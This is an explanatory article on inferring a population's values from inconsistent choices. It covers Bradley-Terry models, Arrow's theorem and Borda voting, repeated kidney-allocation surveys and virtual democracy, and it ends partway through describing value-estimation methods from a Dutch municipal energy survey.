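# Inferring the values of a population whose members disagree and contradict themselves

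## What has to be inferred, and why disagreement and inconsistency get in the way

Preference learning means using people's choices, ratings or comparisons to estimate what they want. Economists use it to study how people choose. AI companies use it to train chatbots. Annotators read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a statistical model learns to predict their picks. Councils do something similar when they ask residents how to spend a budget or where the town's electricity should come from. In each case, the people asking want to know about a whole population but see only some answers from some of its members.

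They also usually want more than a list of popular options. A council drafting subsidies for solar panels can count supporters to see whether the subsidy is popular, but the count won't help next year, when the question is heat pumps. For that, the council needs to know residents' values, which *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) defines as the standards or criteria that justify a person's opinions and actions, such as sustainability or self-determination. A person's value system is their ranking of values together with their judgement of which options serve which values. The judgement matters as much as the ranking, since two residents can both put sustainability first and still disagree about gas because only one of them sees it as a way off coal. Both are hard to infer from a choice alone. Someone who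 has just installed solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both or neither.

### From choices to hidden utilities

The usual model of preference learning gives every option a hidden number, its utility, and treats a person's choices as noisy signs of that number. In the most common version, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone picks option $i$ over option $j$ is

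$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the two utilities. In words: only the gap between the utilities matters, and the wider the gap, the more reliably the person picks the better option. A gap of 0 gives a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Analysts run the formula backwards. If people choose solar over wind three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the estimated gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

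The model constrains choices across pairs, because gaps in utility have to add up. If people choose solar over wind 75% of the time and wind over gas 75% of the time, they must choose solar over gas 90% of the time, because the odds multiply (3 to 1 times 3 to 1 is 9 to 1). *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that, in general, one set of utilities can reproduce the observed choices exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

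When the answers come from many people, analysts commonly pool them and fit a single set of utilities. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreement as noise around a shared truth. That does little harm where people mostly agree. But a 60–40 split between solar and wind could come from a town where everybody slightly prefers solar, or from one where 60% want solar and 40% will fight it. Those towns need different policies, and pairwise answers can't distinguish them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that hidden groups of this kind can't be identified unless people rank at least three options.

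### Four reasons why a person contradicts themselves

A single resident can produce the same puzzle by picking solar over wind in March and wind over solar in April.

Perhaps one answer was a random error, because she was tired or misread the form. Averaging repeated answers works well against this kind of error. If she prefers solar but answers wrongly 30% of the time, one answer is right 70% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is right 78% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 90% of the time.

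A person who chooses differently in March and April may have changed her mind, in which case averaging her choices would wrongly suggest that she was indifferent. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave the same people the same moral dilemmas over several sessions. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, they argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or wandering attention. But both kinds of change look the same in a record of choices.

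Inconsistent answers may come from the wording or format of the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) collects classic findings from behavioural science. People choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate, and they will pick A over B in a direct choice but then rate B higher. Asking more people with the same wording and format only measures this effect more precisely. Consistency checks miss the problem when annotators interpret a word differently, because one may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and each will look perfectly reliable.

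A resident may also be unable to rank her values. She may care about both the landscape and the climate but have no rate at which she would trade one for the other, and a form that requires an answer will still record a choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that such forced choices can make a fully rational person look irrational. Her answers may split 50–50, as an indifferent person's would. But if solar became ten euros cheaper, an indifferent resident would switch to it, while a resident who cannot compare the options would still be unable to choose.

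So averaging removes random error but leaves the other three in place. Ghafouri and colleagues have some evidence of how much this matters in practice. When they removed the annotators who contradicted themselves most from two datasets of human ratings of AI outputs, mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The averages would have stayed roughly the same if those annotators' ratings had only varied at random around everyone else's views. The removed annotators may also hold different values from the rest, so the shift doesn't prove that they had no real opinions. Either way, the choice of which annotators to count as reliable partly determines the result.

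Averages can mislead even when every majority is right. Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, truly worth 2, 1 and 0. A's advantages are hard to spot, so only about 60% of people choose it over B and 60% over C, while B's advantage over C is obvious and 88% choose B. The Bradley-Terry fit then ranks B above A, although A is best and a majority prefers it to each of the others. More votes on the same pairs don't fix this, but evidence other than votes might. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged 31,854 pairs of tilted bars, and found that they took an average of 2.2 seconds over ties and 1.4 seconds over the widest gaps, so their response times contained information about closeness that their answers lacked. This finding may not carry over to very different judgments, such as those about energy policy.

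### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Even if all this cleaning-up succeeded, and an observer knew exactly what a person would do in every situation, the observer still could not work out what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which scores how much the person wants each thing, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour $\pi$, biases and mistakes included, so that $p(R) = \pi$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

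The proof is almost trivial. It uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what the person wants. Other absurd explanations fit equally well. The person may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, or perfectly anti-rational and want the opposite.

An obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this doesn't help. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, the silly ones are among the simplest available. Worse, flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost no length, so simplicity cannot separate a person's wants from their exact opposites. (That a sensible explanation is always more complex than the silly ones is a claim they argue for informally and label a conjecture.)

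Their example is a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. She would want to win in the first case and lose in the second, but she calls in both. Anyone who knew Alice would work out her motive by watching her in other games, but would rely on assumptions about how people think and act.

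Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which wants are plausible, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody can derive from observation alone. The Bradley-Terry formula includes one: that people choose the better option more often than the worse, and err less as the gap between them widens. This is reasonable for slips but fails for biases that push everyone the same way, because the fitted utilities then treat the bias as a preference. Beliefs cause a similar difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the result, known to economists since the 1990s, that choices do not determine both preferences and beliefs without further restrictions. A resident who votes against wind turbines may dislike them, or may think, perhaps wrongly, that they will raise her bills.

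One approach is to ask people for their reasons. Liscio and colleagues do this, and they state their assumption, taken from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deliberating, so a person's values should show up in the reasons they give. People do rationalise, but because the assumption is stated, residents can at least dispute it.

### Consistent people, inconsistent group

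Now grant that every resident has a firm ranking and that the council knows it. Three residents rank solar, wind and gas:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | solar | wind | gas |
| Bram | wind | gas | solar |
| Carla | gas | solar | wind |

Anna and Carla prefer solar to wind, Anna and Bram prefer wind to gas, and Bram and Carla prefer gas to solar. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but together the majorities form a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. Whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner. If the first vote is between solar and wind, solar wins it but then loses to gas, whereas if the first vote is between wind and gas, wind wins it but then loses to solar. A Bradley-Terry fit to these votes gives all three options the same utility, even though none of the three people is indifferent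 between any two of them.

Real votes contain traces of cyclic preferences. In 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on the website Chatbot Arena, Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no single set of scores can represent it, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is small, weakens when ties count as half a win, and could have come from pooling many voters and questions. No individual cycle stood out.

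Kenneth Arrow, an economist, asked in 1951 whether some cleverer procedure than majority voting could avoid the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the five conditions that he wanted such a procedure to meet, in the form now standard:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
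- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- The group's ordering of any two options depends only on how individuals order those two ("independence of irrelevant alternatives").

Arrow's theorem is that with more than two options no procedure meets all five conditions. This rules out only a procedure that works for every conceivable electorate using nothing but rankings, so the political scientist William Riker's conclusion that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion seems much too strong. Actual electorates are often easier. Suppose the town is choosing between no turbines, five and twenty, and each resident has a favourite number and likes the others less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number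 of voters, majority voting then never cycles and the median voter's favourite wins. Discussion may move people towards preferences like these by getting them to see the issue along one dimension, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from 2013 that it sometimes does.

The independence condition can also be criticized. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would have required that the public's ranking of Gore and Bush not depend on anything voters thought about Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot.

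### Rules that give up something

The Borda rule violates independence. It ranks each option by how often people prefer it, on average, to the other options. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose three residents rank solar, wind, gas and two rank wind, gas, solar. Wind gets 7 points, solar 6 and gas 2, so wind wins although a majority prefers solar to it. If gas is taken off the list, solar wins. A defender would say that including gas was informative because it revealed that two people put solar last. A critic would say that the rule rewards dishonesty, since solar's supporters could make solar win here by listing wind last. Under idealised conditions, the standard training of reward models, the scoring functions used to train chatbots, also ranks answers by Borda score.

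Other rules use how satisfied each person would be with each option, not just how they rank the options. Utilitarian aggregation picks the option with the highest total satisfaction, and egalitarian aggregation picks the one that leaves its least satisfied person most satisfied. Suppose a wind farm gives four residents a satisfaction of 9 and the neighbour beside it a 1, while rooftop solar gives all five a 6. Utilitarian aggregation picks the wind farm, which has a total of 37 against 30 for solar, while egalitarian aggregation picks solar because its minimum is 6 rather than 1.

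Both need to compare satisfaction between people, which Arrow thought meaningless. The comparison is also hard in practice, because Bradley-Terry utilities are in units of each person's own consistency. A resident who answers carefully gets larger gaps between utilities than one who answers carelessly, even if they care equally. In the experiment with the bars, sensitivity to the same gap varied sixfold between participants. Simply adding up individually fitted utilities would therefore give more consistent respondents more say.

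People who have to act on a population's answers can respond to these problems in three main ways. They can look for a better rule for combining the answers, one whose failures they are prepared to defend. The participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents vote on projects for public money, provides a way to compare such rules. They can also let people hear evidence and argue before a vote, as Ireland's citizens' assemblies do. Or they can keep several answers instead of looking for one, as some designers of language models now try to do, but then they have to decide who gets which answer.

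## Kidney allocation and answers that change from day to day

Researchers who survey moral preferences usually ask each question once, so they cannot tell a settled view from a passing one. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people up to 20 times which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

They ran two studies, with 30 and 82 participants. Each participant had up to ten sessions over two weeks and compared 60 pairs of fictional patients per session. Six of the pairs came back in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. Boerstler and colleagues designed three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial. They also kept shuffling the patients' positions and the order of the details, to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. Here are an easy pair and a controversial pair from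 the second study:

| | Easy: A | Easy: B | Controversial: A | Controversial: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | normal | overweight | underweight | obese |
| Share of answers | 99% | 1% | 53% | 47% |

Response stability is how often a person gives their own most common answer when the same question is repeated. It averaged 99% for the easy pair and 86% for the controversial pair. The other two controversial pairs in the second study averaged 86% and 88%. In the first study, only one of the three supposedly controversial pairs really divided people, and its stability averaged 90%. Boerstler and colleagues put instability on controversial cases at about 10 to 18%, although their averages for these four pairs range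 only from 10 to 14%.

Participants varied widely around these averages. On the controversial pairs, some never changed their answer while others split theirs evenly, and only 5 of the 52 people in the second study's analysis were perfectly stable on all six pairs. The measure also slightly overstates stability, because each person's "usual" answer is identified after the fact. Someone who answered 20 times by flipping a coin would look 59% stable on average. The analysis covers only people who answered at least half the questions (19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second), and they were probably more careful than those who dropped out.

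### Why the answers move

The evidence suggests that carelessness doesn't explain the changed answers. People took longer over these than over their usual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the controversial pair in the table. In the second study, a window prompted people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so few of the changes can have been mouse slips that they noticed.

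The difficulty of the choice explains more of this instability. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each detail, then summed the weights into a priority score for each patient. On the controversial pairs, the closer the two patients' scores were, the less stable the participant's answers (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability). The number of details on which the patients differed mattered much less. In both pairs in the table, the patients differ on all five details, but in the easy pair nearly every detail favours the same patient.

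This makes it harder to learn people's values from their choices. An easy pair reveals almost nothing about how a person trades years of life against years of waiting, because any sensible trade-off gives the same answer. Only close calls reveal the trade-off, and those are where people's answers change. A changed answer doesn't always mean that a person's values are unsettled, since someone who is firmly indifferent between two patients will also waver.

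Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in people's overall way of deciding. They fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session and used it to predict choices for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. People therefore seem to have resembled their past selves only slightly more than they resembled strangers. Some of the disagreement must come from fitting a model to only 60 answers, so they repeated the analysis with simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, and found that those models agreed on 89% of pairs.

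The paper takes the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed how they decided between sessions. That may be right, but the simulated participants never made slips, and slips alone would lower agreement between sessions. The comparison with strangers is also less surprising than it sounds, because the models of different people drew on all of each person's sessions and so contained less sampling error than the single-session models.

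The later study by Keswani and colleagues, which followed 404 people over three to five sessions, gives better evidence of real change. Models trained on two different sessions with the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but random slips shouldn't produce it, since they are equally likely on any day. The people with the steadiest answers also tended to rely on fewer details over time, perhaps because they had worked out what they cared about, or perhaps because they were tired of reading eight facts about every patient. For the least stable group, models trained on one session usually became less accurate with each later session.

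### Asking for reasons

Interviewing people may help separate those explanations. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public. They asked which facts about a patient should count, then had each person decide three cases aloud, two from the controversial pairs that Boerstler and colleagues had used.

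While explaining their views, four of the 20 changed their minds about whether some fact mattered. One had ruled out considering a patient's future working hours, but began to weigh them in the second case because they seemed to indicate quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted to know more about the patients first. A person who guesses the missing details differently each time will give different answers without any change in values.

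A survey at the start of the interview would have recorded views that the four who changed their minds no longer held at the end. Their later views should count for more, since they had thought about them more. Still, asking people for reasons may draw them towards whatever is easiest to put into words, and 20 interviews can't show whether the new views lasted.

The interviews also revealed rules that the usual models cannot represent. Ten of the 20 people interviewed used cut-offs or similar adjustments. One of them cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small. A model that multiplies each detail by a fixed weight and adds up the results will make systematic errors in predicting such a person's choices.

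### People who would rather flip a coin

Some people would rather not choose between patients. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about who should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient. The 62 in the other could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 30% of their answers.

In the group forced to choose, the more popular patients got 83% of the votes. In the group allowed to flip a coin, they got 89% if the analyst ignores the coin flips and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient, so neither method reproduces the forced vote. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the would-be coin-flippers must have chosen the popular patient when forced, which means they lean the same way as everyone else, but less strongly.

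The result of a vote can depend on whether weak preferences count. McElfresh and colleagues imagine 16 people who prefer X to Y by 10 to 6 when they are forced to choose. When they can also say they are undecided, 4 choose X, 5 choose Y and 7 are undecided. Y now leads, and still leads if each undecided answer counts as half a vote for each option. X won the forced vote only because six of the seven undecided people leaned towards it.

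The most telling example is a pair of patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to the forced choices will infer a wide gap in utility, even though most participants thought the difference too small to decide who gets a kidney.

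But similarity is only one cause of indecision. In a second survey, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations to the answers of the 106 people who had flipped at least one coin. "The patients are too similar" fit best for 29 of them, and "both patients are too deserving" for 22. For another 30, the best fit was a general-purpose neural network, which doesn't show why people hesitate.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave kidney questions from these earlier studies to language models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, all now superseded. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, however that option was worded. They agreed with the human majority on easy pairs of patients, but on several controversial pairs most models favoured the patient whom most people had not chosen. Across 14 cases, 17% of human answers went against the majority, while a model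 departed from its own most common answer between 0.2% and 6% of the time.

The last comparison is between people's disagreement with each other and one model's disagreement with itself, and people are also very consistent with themselves on easy cases. The difference still matters if a single model stands in for a population, because the model will give much the same verdict every time on a question that divides the public. Training on human decisions helps only partly. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions from McElfresh's second survey. With the coin flip available, the models' accuracy on new decisions by the same people rose from 41–46% to 56–66%. The models learned to flip coins, but mostly in cases where the person had not, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had.

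### When errors cancel and when they don't

How much damage inconsistency does to a collective result depends on which way the errors point. Suppose that everybody has a true preference and reports it 86% of the time. If a survey asks once, it records 14% of people wrongly. If it asks three times and takes each person's majority answer, it goes wrong only when at least two of the three answers are wrong:

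$$3 \times 0.14^2 \times 0.86 + 0.14^3 \approx 0.05$$

The 5% figure is correct only if errors are independent and everyone is equally likely to err. It is therefore better to ask on different days, since one bad mood could affect all three answers given on the same day. If half the people never err and the other half err 28% of the time, the average error rate is still 14%, but asking three times reduces it only to about 10%.

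Now suppose that 55% of a population prefers patient A and 45% patient B, and that both camps err 14% of the time. The recorded share for A is

$$0.55 \times 0.86 + 0.45 \times 0.14 \approx 0.54$$

The majority shrinks from 55–45 to 54–46. Symmetric errors reverse the expected result only if people are wrong more than half the time, but they do make the majority harder to detect. A survey needs about twice as many respondents to reach the same confidence, and in a group of exactly 100 people, a single round of answers has about a 12% chance of putting B ahead.

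One-sided errors are more dangerous. If A's supporters err 14% of the time and B's supporters never do, A's recorded share falls from 55% to 47% (0.55 × 0.86), and B wins. If the errors were independent, asking each person three times and taking the majority answer would bring A's share back up to 52%. But if a confusing description misleads the same 14% of A's supporters every time, repeating the question won't help. Shuffling the patients' positions, as the kidney studies did, only protects against a habit of picking the patient on the left.

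### Letting models of people vote

Nobody can poll the public every time a hospital has a kidney to allocate. Virtual democracy is a proposal to predict people's votes instead. People answer sample questions, a computer learns a model of each person's preferences, and the models' predictions are counted as votes on each new case.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, tried a version of this on data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome by features such as the number and age of the victims, and learned how much weight each person gave to each feature. Because a car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million models, they averaged the weights into a single model that scores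 the possible outcomes.

They also prove that, with the averaged model, almost any reasonable voting rule would accept the outcome with the highest score. This makes the choice of voting rule matter less, but the averaged model treats the population's rankings as random variation around one set of scores, so it can't represent a Condorcet cycle even if the real people's preferences contain one. The individual models are also unreliable, because each is based on about 14 comparisons. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) avoids individual models because of their low accuracy and instead uses a model of each country as a voter.

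A parallel project by Freedman and colleagues concerned kidney exchange, in which a computer matches donors with patients. As Noothigattu and colleagues describe it, 289 people compared eight types of patient, and their choices determined a weight for each type. The algorithm still matched as many patients as possible, and used the weights only to break ties between equally large sets of matches. Noothigattu and colleagues object that the weights reflect how many people prefer one patient to another, rather than how much more they value saving that patient. If 90% of people would pick a young patient over an old one, the young patient gets nine times the weight, although few of those people may think that saving the young patient is nine times as valuable. Similarly, most people might pick the patient who has three drinks a week over the one who has four, but consider saving either almost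 equally valuable.

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes WeBuildAI, a system for a non-profit that distributes donated food, which comes closer to a real vote. The voters are donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and employees. Each made about 100 comparisons between possible recipients, based on details such as distance and the date of the last donation. When food arrives, a model of each voter ranks hundreds of recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. The participants decided how much weight each of the four groups gets. The models predict about 90% of comparisons correctly.

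### Why the Borda rule tolerates bad predictions

Since one prediction in ten is wrong, Kahng and colleagues looked for a voting rule that would give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones. They assume that each predicted ranking scatters around the voter's true ranking, with probability

$$P(\text{predicted ranking}) \propto \phi^{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order and $\phi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the noise. Under this assumption, options next to each other in a voter's ranking often swap places, and options far apart almost never do.

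They prove that if one option leads another by a large enough margin in average Borda score, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. Most errors move an option only a place or two in one voter's ranking, and over many voters these small shifts can't close a large gap. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, low noise caused no reversals, and under heavy noise reversals became rare as the gap widened.

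This guarantee does not extend to rules that follow the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form no cycle. Kahng and colleagues' proof uses a case like this one. Suppose there are ten possible recipients, and 52% of voters rank a food pantry first and a shelter second, while 48% rank the shelter first and the pantry last. A majority prefers the pantry. If the models swap neighbouring options 10% of the time, they wrongly predict that a tenth of the pantry's supporters prefer the shelter, which cuts the pantry's share to about 47%. They make almost no errors in the other direction, because the shelter's supporters rank the two options nine places apart. The predicted majority therefore favours the shelter, even though the errors are random.

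The Borda rule avoids this reversal only because it also puts the shelter ahead on the true rankings, where the shelter averages about 8.5 points and the pantry 4.7. So the theorem shows that prediction errors rarely change what the Borda rule recommends, but it doesn't show that the recommendation is right. Someone who thinks a 52% majority should win will reject the recommendation even if the predictions are perfect.

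The rules may also differ less in practice than the proofs suggest. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) found that the two most robust rules were Borda and Copeland's rule, one of those that follow pairwise majorities, in simulated elections where all the votes scattered around one shared ranking. A more serious limit is that the guarantee for Borda requires voters' errors to be independent. If every model omits cut-offs, or is trained on choices that exaggerate small differences, the errors can all be in the same direction, and adding voters won't remove them.

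### Minorities in an averaged model

Even if everyone is modelled perfectly, averaging the models can still be a problem when people disagree. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse the averaging step that Noothigattu and colleagues used. They consider a simplified population of two groups, with everyone in a group thinking alike. Each group's weights form an arrow, and the averaged model is the arrow between them. If cases are spread evenly in all directions, any two models give different answers on a share of cases equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180°.

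If the arrow of a 30% minority is at right angles to the majority's, the two groups disagree on half of all cases. The averaged arrow lies 23° from the majority's arrow and 67° from the minority's, so the minority gets its way in 23/90 of the disputes, or 26%, slightly less than its share of the population. Its influence shrinks as the groups move further apart, to 13% of disputes when they are 150° apart and none when they are exactly opposed.

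That is a demanding standard, though. In the same population, an ordinary majority vote on each case would give the minority nothing at all, so averaging is actually the more generous of the two. But its generosity depends on honesty. In the right-angle example, the majority could report an arrow tilted 25° further away from the minority, and the average would land exactly on the majority's true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever strategic reporting settles into a stable pattern in which neither group gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. (Sometimes no such pattern exists.)

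One alternative they discuss is to draw a voter at random and follow that person's preferences. A 30% minority then wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. But two identical patients could get opposite verdicts depending on which voter was drawn, which is hard to defend to the one who didn't get the kidney. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* instead explores voting rules that aim to give groups their proportional share of influence over a series of decisions.

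## An energy survey in Friesland where choices and reasons conflict

The kidney interviews suggested that people's reasons contain information about their values that is missing from their choices, but only 20 people took part. In the spring of 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in Friesland, collected both from a much larger group. It needed a policy for producing more sustainable energy, and 1,376 people divided 100 points among six directions the policy could take. They could then explain in writing why they had given points to each one. For some residents, the points suggested one set of values and the reasons another. Researchers at Delft University of Technology later used the answers to compare ways of working out what such people value.

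### How the survey worked

The municipality used Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE), an online survey in which people see a government's options, the effects of each and the limits the government faces, and then advise it what to do. Mouter, Shortall and colleagues (2021) explain in *Including young people, cutting time and producing useful outcomes* that economists originally designed PVE as an alternative to cost-benefit analysis. Participants chose public projects within a fixed budget, and the economists used their choices to estimate what each project was worth to society. The format also suits consultation, because it takes most people only 20 to 30 minutes and the limit, which in Friesland was the 100 points, forces them to make trade-offs.

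Forty-five people helped to draft the options. Spruit and Mouter (2020) describe the options as prompts for discussion, not actual plans, in *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente*, the original report on the survey.

| Option | Average points | Share who gave it nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 31.6 | 12% |
| Residents do it themselves | 23.4 | 20% |
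| The market decides | 9.9 | 44% |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 16.2 | 28% |
| Storage, as "the battery of the Netherlands" | 13.9 | 29% |
| Supplying energy to the rest of the country | 5.1 | 58% |

Itten and Mouter (2022) report in *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation* that the results went to a forum of 15 residents, who turned them into recommendations, so the totals did not decide the policy. The council approved the recommendations unanimously.

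The participants were not representative of the population. Among those who gave their details, 62% had higher education, compared with 26% in the province, and only about a quarter were women. About 45% generated their own sustainable energy, while 13% of the municipality's households had solar panels. Spruit and Mouter reweighted the answers by gender, age and education in turn, and no average moved by more than about two points. Interest in sustainable energy also affected the answers, but they lacked the figures to reweight by it. Other things being equal, people who generated their own energy gave about four points more to both "residents do it themselves" and storage, according to a regression in the appendix of *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation*.

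### From 3,229 reasons to five values

Only 876 people explained any of their points, giving 3,229 reasons in total. Four annotators read these and agreed on a list of 18 values. Liscio and colleagues kept five that the annotators had found at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness (509 times), leadership (458), nature and landscape (433), self-determination (391) and cooperation (307).

The annotators found fairness in sharing benefits and burdens 185 times, too few to meet the cutoff. Yet when the survey asked separately about worries, 14% of those who described one raised fairness. One resident feared that the region would fill up with wind turbines for the big cities in the west, and compared it to Groningen, where locals had suffered the damage from gas extraction while the whole country profited. Spruit and Mouter suggest that fairness came up less when residents explained their points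 because they didn't see any of the six options as fairer than the others. If so, inferring values from choices has a general weakness, because people can care a great deal about a value without it affecting their choices when every option threatens it equally.

The labels also group different views together. "Leadership" covers residents who want the municipality to help them, those who want it to supervise and those who want it to compel. The labels also don't show whether a value counts for or against an option. Liscio and colleagues describe them as marking values that supported a choice, but one of the original report's examples of the landscape label is a reason against an option. A resident wrote that the municipality was far too beautiful to supply the rest of the country with energy.

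### What counts as a contradiction

Suppose most people who support a subsidy for solar panels do so for the sake of sustainability, but one resident who supports it mentions only cost in her written reason. Liscio and colleagues treat this as a conflict between her choice and her reason, and give several possible explanations. The person or computer that read her reason may have misunderstood it. She may see the subsidy differently from her neighbours, as a way to save money. Or she may hold one value and act on another, as people often do.

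Another possible explanation is that the reader has seen only part of what a participant thinks. In the Friesland survey, most of the labels for large-scale generation in a few places concerned the landscape, because residents hoped this option would spare it elsewhere. The summary of the original report quotes a participant who called large-scale generation the most efficient, which suggests that she cares about cost and not about the view. The report later quotes what appears to be the same answer at greater length, including a further reason, that a few sites pollute the horizon least.

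### The value-option matrix

To find conflicts automatically, Liscio and colleagues needed a starting assumption about which values go with which options. They recorded this assumption in a value-option matrix, a table with a 1 where a value is relevant to an option and a 0 where it isn't. Every participant starts with the same matrix, which has a 1 wherever the annotators found a value in at least 20 reasons for an option.

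The simplest way to estimate a resident's values from her points, method C (for "choices"), gives each value all the points that she gave to the options it is relevant to:

$$U(v) = \sum_{o} VO(v,o) \times c_o$$

Here $U(v)$ is the score of value $v$, $VO(v,o)$ is the 1 or 0 in the matrix, and $c_o$ is the number of points she gave to option $o$. In the paper's example, a resident gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points:

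| Value | Municipality (10) | Residents (20) | Market (30) | Few places (20) | Storage (0) | Supplier (20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Landscape scores 70 because it is relevant to every option except the market, which got 30 points. Sorting the scores gives her estimated ranking: cost-effectiveness, cooperation, landscape, leadership, self-determination.

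The matrix determines much of this ranking, however people divide their points. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options, so it scores 100 for everyone who uses all their points, and always comes first or ties for first. Cooperation is relevant to every option that leadership is, and to one more, so leadership can never rank above it. Points given to the two most popular options don't separate the values, because all five are relevant to both. In the survey, 32 people gave all their points to the municipality and 18 gave all of theirs to residents doing it themselves. These are nearly opposite views about who should be in charge, but method C gives both groups the same five-way tie.

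### How a written reason changes the estimate

The other four methods use the reasons. Method M (for "motivations") ignores the points and counts how many of a resident's reasons mention each value. If three mention leadership and one mentions landscape, leadership comes first, landscape second, and the other three values tie for last.

Method TB uses reasons only to break ties. Suppose a resident divides her points 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0, so that leadership and cooperation both score 80. If she mentions cooperation in at least one of her reasons and leadership in none, TB ranks cooperation higher.

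Method MC adjusts a resident's copy of the matrix to fit her stated reasons. Suppose she cites one value as her reason for supporting an option, but her points rank another value higher and she doesn't mention that other value anywhere. The analyst then assumes that the unmentioned value was irrelevant to her support for that option, changes its entry for the option from 1 to 0 in the resident's copy, and recalculates her scores.

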